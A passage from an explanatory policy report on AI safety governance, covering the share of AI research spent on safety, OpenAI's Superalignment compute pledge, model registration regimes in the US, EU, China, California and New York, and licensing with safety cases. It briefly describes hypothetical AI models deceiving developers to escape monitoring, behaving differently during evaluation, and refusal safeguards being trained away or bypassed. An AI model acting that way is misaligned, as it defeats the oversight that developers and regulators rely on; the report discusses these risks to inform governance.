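A company that counted all its human-feedback training as safety might come much closer to a third without changing what it does. If it counted only research on dangers from future systems, it would report a small share. The list in *Science* doesn't settle which work counts, because "oversight and honesty" could describe either kind. The definition could exclude work a company needs to do anyway to sell its product. That would fit the scientists' purpose, but an auditor would have to guess what the company would have done without the spending rule.

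### Where the 1 to 3% came from

In their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety, citing two analyses from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They did not measure spending. Ashwin Acharya co-wrote both the *Science* paper and one of the analyses.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers by their citations. They looked for work on robustness, on interpretability, and on reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be. A keyword search gave them 42 clusters, which they cut to 13 by reading titles. They then sampled papers from each cluster and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers looked relevant. Those eight held 15,197 papers. The largest, with 4,406, was almost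 entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a photograph of a school bus altered imperceptibly so that a classifier labels it an ostrich. Adversarial examples are a real safety problem, but a very different one from an AI system escaping human control.

Toner and Acharya called their work an initial, exploratory look. They warned that the clusters contained some irrelevant papers and missed relevant ones elsewhere.

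The other analysis comes from the centre's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). According to its account of the method, ETO labelled articles by hand as safety research or not, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords. It kept the rules whose positive labels were right at least 74% of the time and used them to train a classifier. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an ETO update with data to the end of 2023, counted about 45,000 safety articles since 2018, roughly 2% of all AI research. Safety research more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but its share stayed low because the rest of AI research was growing too.

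ETO deliberately defines AI safety broadly, including bias, explainability and the training of users, so the share of research concerned mainly with catastrophe would be less than 2%. In other ways, its definition is narrower than the scientists' demand. It excludes the use of AI to detect cyber intrusions, which Bengio and colleagues would fund as a defence, and tends to exclude public policy, although the Oxford scientists wanted governments to pay for research on governance. ETO also doesn't count articles published only in Chinese, which is a significant gap because Chinese and Western scientists made the demand jointly.

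Even a perfect count of papers would be a poor measure of spending, because one paper may need only a laptop and another several million dollars of computing. Companies also have good commercial reasons to publish safety work and keep secret whatever improves their models, so their publications probably overstate the share of their research that goes to safety. The 1 to 3% figure supports the claim that safety was a small part of AI research, but the 24.5-fold increase only illustrates what that would mean if spending were split the same way as papers.

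### Newer estimates

The best direct figure for a company comes from Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The paper covers how the company divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the right kind of measure, but it covers only one company for one week, and the company itself decided what counted as safety. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

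Estimates from public output are much weaker. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used a language model to classify 378 posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. The share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But one commenter pointed out that the count missed safety work on a separate Anthropic blog, and another objected that the companies publish little of the research that improves their best models. Finke had already said that the link between this measure and what it was meant to estimate was dubious.

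The measured amount of safety research can change several times over depending on how safety is defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, dating from 2020 to March 2025. It found that 1,178 of them, about one in eight, were on safety and reliability. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used a much stricter definition, counting only work on making large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely. It found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

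The table shows how far each starting point lies from a third.

| Estimate | What it measures | Safety's share | Increase needed if other work stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 2% | 24.5 times |
| EconoTimes, reporting Anthropic | One company's AI research computing, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | 7.8 times |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | About 12.5% | 3.5 times |

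Each of these figures measures something different, so they do not form a trend. But all of them are well below a third, even the one with the broadest definition.

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that spending on safety roles looks like "a rounding error" compared with spending on more powerful systems. Olson calls the underlying estimate rough.

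Figures for governments are even scarcer. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, gives the American AI Safety Institute's annual budget in 2024 as $10 million, against $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison shows how little the United States was spending on a public body for AI safety, but not what share of its AI research money went to safety. Finding that share would require classifying the grants of every agency that funds AI, which would raise the same arguments over definitions.

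### OpenAI's 20%

No leading developer has come closer to the scientists' demand than OpenAI did on 5 July 2023, about three months before the Ditchley Park meeting. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It needed the compute because it wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run that system on a huge scale.

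The words "secured to date" made this a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, 20% of what it had secured by July 2023 would have been about 2% of its total two years later.

By May 2024, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25, moving its remaining members to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a much smaller amount in the regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to interpret the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first with most of the total in the final year.

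In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that the team had only 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to four people who had worked on or closely with it. A researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she replied that the commitment had never been realistic. Team members thought the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The blogger Zvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

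Most of these sources are anonymous, and some had left the company on bad terms. But Leike wrote publicly in 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and two investigations nearly two years apart agree on the main point. OpenAI told United States senators in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping to it. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute, but it also said the computing power was for aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety in general.

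The four years end in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI could still keep its promise. It is hard to give the company much credit for that, because it recruited researchers with a pledge that had no yearly schedule or outside check, and it could decide afterwards which work counted. Leike told *The New Yorker* that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

### Is a third the right amount?

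The scientists give no reason in their texts for choosing a third rather than a quarter or a half. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, said in the University of Oxford release that a third "should be the minimum", without explaining why. The figure is best understood as a political target, large enough that a company could not meet it by hiring a few more people. That is a reasonable basis for a round number, but a government would need a stronger justification to write it into law.

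Economists have begun to study what such a rule might achieve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. If the computing power for extra safety research comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, and safety researchers have more time to learn before each one.

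In Gan's main case, the laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research, with the most at the start. This lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did at most one percentage point better. In the arithmetic above, a company could therefore leave C unchanged and still get nearly all of the benefit. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. They also do not favor one third over other shares, and Gan's rule, in which the share starts high and then falls, differs from the scientists' constant minimum.

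### Who would do the work?

There may not be enough people to spend the money well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time-equivalent workers, up from about 300 in 2022, and that non-technical AI safety has another 500. If the technical workforce kept doubling every three years, a 24.5-fold increase would take about 14 years. A company under pressure to spend a third of its AI research and development budget on safety by next year would probably fund weak projects or relabel existing work as safety.

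But a good part of the money would go on computing, and OpenAI had the researchers but not the chips. Machine-learning researchers can also change field, and OpenAI's announcement was aimed at people who had never worked on alignment. Bengio and colleagues suggested that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises in advance to pay for a product that meets a given standard. Governments would then pay for results without having to find the right researchers first. AI systems may also do more of the work. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research and development already used about 12% of its AI research computing in the same July week.

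The shortage is a better argument against spending a third immediately than against ever spending that much. The Venice scientists' funds would grow over time, which would avoid most of the problem.

### Relabelling and research that serves both ends

If a law set the share at a third, the cheapest way for a company to comply would be to call more of its work safety, and the definitions above are loose enough to allow that. After Leike resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described an approach centred on testing the models then under development, with what they called "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn contrasts this with the Superalignment team's theoretical work on future systems, but an accountant could reasonably record both as safety spending.

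Outside auditors could limit abuse if they could see project records and how computing power is used, and if a public body published a list of what counts as safety research. They would still have trouble with the balance of research within the list, because a company could meet the full one-third share by funding only the safety research that suits it. Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing before release, and give less attention than before to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

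A related worry is that safety research can speed up AI. Training with human feedback helped turn language models into products, and the automated researcher that OpenAI wanted to build for alignment could presumably have worked on capabilities too. Gan finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside unless that research also advances capabilities, in which case some safety spending brings the danger closer.

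This objection is serious, but it applies to some safety work more than others. Tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse do relatively little to make a model more powerful. Companies already have a reason to pay for safety work that improves their products, so the case for requiring a share is strongest for work they would otherwise neglect. Requiring a smaller percentage under a narrow definition of safety might achieve more than requiring a third under a definition that counts everything. The scientists did not suggest this alternative. Bengio and colleagues also proposed liability for foreseeable harm, partly because it would give companies a reason to invest in safety without anyone setting a percentage.

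### Has anyone adopted a share?

No government, major public funder or frontier developer appears to have committed to spending a third, or any other fixed share, of its AI research budget on safety. OpenAI's pledge covered part of the computing power it held on one date. Anthropic has published a measurement without a target.

Some people who want to slow AI development still support the idea. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research, which developers would have to conduct openly. Computing power is easier to measure than budgets, and open research would let outsiders examine the work as well as the total computing power used for it.

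## Registering advanced models with governments

A government cannot supervise an AI model that it doesn't know about. Most governments learn of a new model when its developer announces it, and by then the company's own staff may have been using it for months. Registration is meant to help governments find out sooner.

Registration looks like the mildest of the scientists' demands, because a developer that registers a model does not have to wait for anyone's approval. Governments have partly adopted it. The United States had a version for about fifteen months, and the European Union and China have versions now. But much of what is treated as registration is a weaker duty to publish or report information about risk, which does not give officials a list of the models that exist.

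### Three versions of the demand

Read literally, the Oxford phrase "creation, sale or use" means that the developer, any company that sells access to the model, and the customer all have to file. Because the duty extends to open-source copies and derivatives (versions altered with further training), a hospital running its own copy of a powerful open model would appear on the register alongside the laboratory that trained it. Officials would know where dangerous models are as well as who made them, but they would have an enormous number of filings to read.

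The Beijing version drops sale and use and adds training runs, which reduces the number of filings and makes the first one happen months earlier. The "levers" that IDAIS participants wanted governments to have matter just as much, because without them an authority could see a dangerous model spreading but not stop it.

Bengio and colleagues proposed lifelong registration, in which a model's filing would expand as the model developed. They also proposed monitoring supercomputer use, which could reveal unregistered training runs.

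### What happens to a filing

The scientists left most of the procedure open, but their texts contain enough detail to piece one together. A developer planning a training run that will cross the threshold would first notify the authority of who is training the model, where, and on what data. It would then add safety test results as they come in and describe how it protects the model from theft. It would update the file if it released the model or found new dangers in it after release.

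The Oxford statement, in the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI released, also says developers should share with the authorities comprehensive risk assessments, their policies for managing risk, and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release. Asking for predictions is especially clever because an official doesn't need much technical skill to compare them with what happened. If a developer's predictions keep failing, it does not understand its own models very well.

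The authority then has to act on the registration. It could ask questions, send in auditors or, in the Beijing version, stop the model from spreading. Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development, and to be able to examine its inner workings and train it further. They criticised policies that only required companies to report the results of voluntary or vaguely specified tests shortly before release.

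The verification research proposed in Venice might eventually let one state check another's "declarations of significant training runs". IDAIS participants suggested methods including audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips.

### The American duty that lasted fifteen months

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day before the scientists released their Oxford statement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), already contained something very close to what they wanted.

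According to the law firm Brownstein's chart of the order, companies had to tell the federal government about any "ongoing or planned activities" to train the models it covered. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Anyone who acquired, built or held a potential large computing cluster had to report it and its total computing power. The Beijing scientists also used planned training runs as their trigger, and the cluster reports would have provided part of the supercomputer monitoring described in the *Science* paper.

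This was actual registration, though few developers had to do it. According to the law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the order covered only models that posed a serious risk to security or similar interests and met certain technical requirements, including a compute threshold. The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports every quarter, but it never finalised the rule.

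President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The White House wrote in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The White House was objecting more to what the reports might lead to than to the reports themselves. Its description fairly reflects what the scientists had in mind, since they wanted registration as one part of a much stricter system. The revocation also exposed the weakness of building a register on an executive order, which a president can end with one signature.

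### Europe registers models, China registers services

The EU's AI Act is the closest law now in force to the register the scientists asked for. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could spread across the European market. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's main criterion, or of learning that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model meets the criterion once its training compute passes a set figure. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they can often know before training ends that a model will pass that figure. The Commission must publish a list of the models.

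The notice is short, but the developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's training, data and testing, and hand it over when the Commission's AI Office asks. It has to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission may also evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it may order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which gives it the powers that the Beijing scientists asked for. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

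China's registration rules came earlier and focused instead on influence over the public. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended this requirement to generative AI offered to the public and added a security assessment. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process. In practice, companies wait to complete it before launching, so the filing works partly as a licence.

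A Chinese filing includes a lot of information about data, which the *Science* paper also asked for, but the assessor samples the data mainly for illegal content. The tests of the finished model likewise focus on whether its output undermines state power or national unity, discriminates, or infringes someone's rights. A model could pass them and still be able to give expert help with a cyberattack. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a purely internal model doesn't need a filing however capable it is. The Chinese system is close to Oxford's "use" in one respect, because an app built on somebody else's filed model needs a lighter registration with the regulator's local office.

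An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but doesn't create a register of models.

### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) does not create a register. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they release a model. For most developers, the report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, and must publish and follow a framework for handling such risk.

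Two duties require developers to report privately to the state. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that this second duty responds to the concern that models used only by a company's employees can also be dangerous, for instance by evading the company's oversight. But the law doesn't require the summary to list the models in use or in training.

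Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls this kind of transparency insufficient but credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments. The advocacy group is right that disclosure alone will not stop a dangerous model. SB 53 is even weaker as a substitute for registration, because the state learns how a company thinks about risk but not necessarily what the company has built.

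New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information goes out of date. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed, according to a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

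New York registers companies, so a developer could train new models without changing its statement. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also write rules for additional reporting. New York might therefore be able to turn its list of companies into a register of models without a new law, though a company would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond the items the legislature listed.

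The rest of the New York law closely follows California's but is stricter in places. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

### A voluntary window in Washington

The Trump administration returned to the issue in 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators. CIO Dive called the result "a striking about-face". An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of the president's advisers thought too long.

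The review concerns cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, so officials could hear about some models early. But companies don't have to ask. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out or officials define the covered models narrowly.

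Three weeks after the signing, the White House was still urging Meta to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). The administration settled the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't easily tell what participating companies had agreed to show.

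The order says it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. That list does not include a duty to notify the government that a model exists. It is less clear whether a president could impose such a duty without Congress. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* reports the argument that existing national-security statutes offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". But submitting a model is a bigger demand than reporting that it exists, and Biden had found a basis for requiring reports by executive order.

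*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a bill in Congress under which developers would report critical safety incidents to an under secretary. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. According to PolicyRisk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use if catastrophe were imminent. The bill would also displace the laws in California and New York and a newer one in Illinois, so states could stop receiving filings before the federal government started to receive them.

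### One model, seen from six places

Suppose a large Californian company with an office in New York starts training a frontier model on 1 February 2027 and finishes on 1 May. Its engineers then use the model for six months to write code and run experiments. On 1 November the company releases it in the United States and Europe. If the rules stay as they stood in late 2026, with New York's law in force, the authorities would learn of the model at very different times.

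| Rule | Kind of duty | When the authority learns of the model |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, had it survived | Registration of training runs and models | Before 1 February, as a planned run |
| EU AI Act | Registration of models | Around the start of training, if the company accepts that the duty already applies; otherwise around 1 November |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Perhaps by August, in a summary that need not name the model; for certain on 1 November |
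| New York's RAISE Act | Registration of companies, with disclosure | The same as California, although the company itself is on file before February |
| US order of 2026 | Voluntary access | Whenever the company chooses, or never |
| Chinese filing rules, if the company and its customers were Chinese | Registration of services | Shortly before 1 November |

The European entry is uncertain because the AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the European market and excludes research and development before that point. A company that always meant to sell its model in Europe has little excuse for waiting, but one that says it hasn't decided can argue that it has no obligations to the EU until it does, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

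A safety incident could alert states to the model sooner. If the model deceived its developers in June to escape their monitoring, they would have to tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Both laws count such deception as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A state might therefore first learn of a model from a report that it had already become dangerous.

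So from February to May, no American authority would be entitled to know that this model was in training. The revoked order is the only rule in the table under which a government would clearly have learned of it in advance.

### Copies, foreign developers and secret use

Open-weight models are the hardest to register because anyone can download the published weights and alter them. CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, put the cost of such changes at a few hundred dollars, compared with tens of millions to train the original, and warned that users can easily train away a model's refusal to help with dangerous tasks. This is why the Oxford scientists included derivatives. But few people who alter a model at home would register it, and the authority could not find those who didn't.

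California and New York avoid the problem by excluding people who modify another company's model with little computing power. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change takes a large amount of computing power relative to the original. These limits seem sensible for paperwork, but the most dangerous version of a model may go unregistered as a result.

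A register can still help if developers must file before they release a model's weights. Officials who know about a model during training have some time to study it and raise objections while there is still only one copy. After release, they can do little more than monitor it. NTIA, the US agency that advises presidents on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to oversee them and gather evidence in case restrictions are needed later. Registration is better suited to that role than to tracking every copy.

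Governments can regulate foreign developers more easily if those developers want customers in their territory. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and New York's law covers models operating even partly in the state. Neither law covers a laboratory that trains a model abroad and keeps it there. Biden's order tried to narrow this gap with requirements on American cloud companies that rent computing power to foreign customers. The scientists' Venice proposal would address it by having every country with advanced developers keep a register, which other countries could eventually verify. No government has agreed to this so far.

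SB 53's public report doesn't cover models used only inside a company, partly because of how the law is drafted. The report is required when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Starting the duty at training, as the Beijing scientists proposed, would remove most of the gap. Companies may object, with some justification, that training plans are among their most valuable secrets. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern about the 2026 order: sensitive model details and data on cyber threats collected in federal systems could become a target for attackers. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests and limit who may read the summaries. A short notice that a training run has begun would also reveal much less than a full technical file.

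None of this deals with a company that doesn't file. Monitoring supercomputers would catch some of these companies, and employees could report others. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act, that act would let employees report to the under secretary without protecting their jobs. This is a serious omission for a register that depends on honest filing.

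### Who reads the filings

California sends its reports to an office that handles earthquakes and wildfires. New York chose its financial regulator, the US federal government chose an intelligence agency, and China chose the body that polices the internet. Each has some relevant experience, but none was set up to judge whether an AI model could help build a biological weapon. If nobody competent reads a company's filing, it may be worse than no filing, because the company can later say that it told the government.

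New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its system, with the department setting each developer's share, which at least ties the office's income to its work, while the federal order of 2026 relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats that the order assigned to it, and that the resources for developing the classified tests were also unclear.

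Bengio and colleagues thought national institutions would need far more money and talent than almost any current plan would provide. They also doubted that governments could build the necessary expertise quickly, even with the money. They therefore proposed safety cases, which would give officials an argument to check instead of a large amount of data to interpret. This makes the officials' work easier, but requires much more of the company than registration does.

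## Licensing and proof of safety before release

Licensing lets a government block a model's release, whereas registration only gives it information about the model. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model only after finding a serious systemic risk, so a model stays on the market if the evidence is unclear. Evidence about frontier models is often unclear, so the burden of proof could decide more cases than the safety standard. Bengio and colleagues reject the idea that powerful new systems are "safe unless proven unsafe" and put the burden on developers because current tests can easily miss problems.

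### From a veto to a delay

The scientists never settled on one version of this demand. The table runs roughly from the strictest to the mildest.

| Text | Models covered | What the developer has to do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Models about to be deployed, and the most advanced ones during training too | Demonstrate that the model will not cross red lines | Regulators |
| Venice, 2024 | Models above an early-warning threshold | Submit a safety case before further training or deployment | Independent experts, if the state chooses to require their approval |
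| *Science*, 2024 | Exceptionally capable future systems | Obtain a licence, once governments start to require one | Governments |
| London, 2026 | Models above a threshold of cyber capability | Allow testing and, where necessary, delay release | Governments and developers set the threshold together |

Only the Oxford version, in the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI released, routinely gives regulators the decision. IDAIS participants in Venice also wanted developers to convince domestic authorities, but did not explain what happens if an authority is not convinced and has no power to refuse.

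For systems that would need a licence, Bengio and colleagues also want governments to be able to halt development when worrying capabilities appear, restrict the systems' autonomy in key social roles, and require security that would withstand hackers working for a state. These restrictions would last "until adequate protections are ready". For a system that might escape human control, they are stricter than anything in the Venice statement.

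The London scientists chose delay because they were mainly worried about criminals and terrorists. In the text published by Tsinghua AIR, they explain that postponing release leaves time to assess the danger and fix the flaws a model could exploit. Trusted defenders would get the model early to do this work. For biology, they proposed levels of oversight like those for laboratories, which need stricter containment to handle more dangerous germs. These measures make sense against misuse by outsiders, but they do little about a model that is already dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. The Oxford version would have covered that case by requiring proof of safety during training.

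### Market access as a penalty

A developer can avoid a national licensing requirement by moving to a country without one. To prevent this, IDAIS participants in Beijing proposed shutting countries out of global markets if their rules failed an international audit.

The auditors would examine a government's rules and would not have to approve every model themselves. In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already does something similar by assessing whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. Airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States, which gives them a good reason to want a competent regulator at home.

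The Beijing scientists thought their version would "effectively" prevent the development and deployment of systems that breach red lines. That seems optimistic, because the penalty would hurt a careful company in a country with bad rules but barely touch a government building AI for its own army with no plans to sell it. The scheme also depends on the countries with the largest markets, above all the United States and China, letting foreigners audit their laws. If those countries stayed out, the ones that joined would mostly be shutting themselves out of the best technology.

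### One application from start to finish

Suppose a developer has partly trained a model, and tests suggest that it is getting close to giving real help with biological weapons. The model has passed an early-warning threshold, so the limited testing that the Venice scientists thought sufficient for weaker models is no longer enough.

The developer applies for permission to do something specific, such as finish training, let the public use the model through a website, or publish the weights. The application has to be specific because a safety case only shows that a system is safe for a stated use. A model might be safe enough when a filter blocks dangerous questions, but much too dangerous when anyone can download it.

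The application includes a safety case. Bengio and colleagues want it to identify the hazards, describe the precautions, model possible outcomes and make claims that evidence could disprove. One such claim would be that people without training in biology get no further towards making a dangerous virus with the model than with a search engine. Testers can check this by recruiting such people, giving half of them the model and comparing the results. The Venice scientists wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. For the most advanced systems, the safety case would also cover the company's incentives and lines of responsibility, because a good filter protects less if a manager can switch it off to meet a launch date.

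Outside experts then try to find flaws in the argument. They might train the model further on biology papers to find out what a thief could do with the weights. The authority compares their findings with a level of risk it fixed in advance. If it fixes the level after seeing the results, the developer cannot know beforehand what to prove, and officials can favour one company over another.

The authority can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Likely conditions include identity checks for users of the riskiest functions, monitoring for misuse, and strong protection of the model's weights. A developer that was refused could reapply with better safeguards.

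Approval also has to be reversible. If a safety case assumes that the filter stops nearly all dangerous requests, and six months later somebody publishes a simple way round it, the case no longer holds and the licence should be withdrawn. The Venice scientists proposed automated checks that a safety case's assumptions remain true, with a safe shutdown if someone runs the model in a setting the case did not cover. This can work for a model on the developer's own computers, but nobody can do it reliably once the weights are on thousands of hard drives.

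### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

The procedure resembles the certification of an airliner. The manufacturer has to produce evidence that the design is safe, and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough and can ground the aircraft later. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, takes the US Federal Aviation Administration as the model for regulating AI. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which would itself need the regulator's approval.

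Engineers who test a wing know what they are measuring. American and European rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. If the wing holds, every wing built to the same design should hold too, and the extra 50% allows for errors.

Tests of an AI model are much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000. If the public makes a million attempts of the same kind, around a thousand could still succeed. This estimate also assumes that attackers will try the same sorts of things as the testers, but they have good reason to try others.

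Bengio and colleagues accept this limit, writing that tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". A model that fails at a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one, or after someone gives it better tools. It may also behave differently during evaluation.

They conclude that decisions about red lines need large safety margins. But there is no unit for measuring dangerous capability, so a regulator can't require one and a half times as much safety as necessary. The early-warning threshold is a rough substitute that lets an authority intervene when a model can do the easier steps of a dangerous task, without waiting until it can do all of them. This will sometimes hold back a model that would never have been able to do the rest.

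### From the Senate to Anthropic

American politicians were already discussing AI licensing when the scientists who demanded it met at Ditchley Park in October 2023. In May of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take a licence away. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before the subcommittee in July. In September its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license advanced general-purpose models.

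Congress did not pass the framework, and the companies lost their enthusiasm. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Anthropic spent these years supporting transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei gives a reasonable explanation. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so a strict law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry, and the effects of a new technology are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. Legislators could at least make companies disclose their tests and incidents, then use what they learned to write a better law.

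By June 2026 Amodei thought the time for this had passed. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model, had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release only if these risks were unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

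### Amodei's November proposals

The June plan covered releases. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also cover what companies do with unreleased models. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

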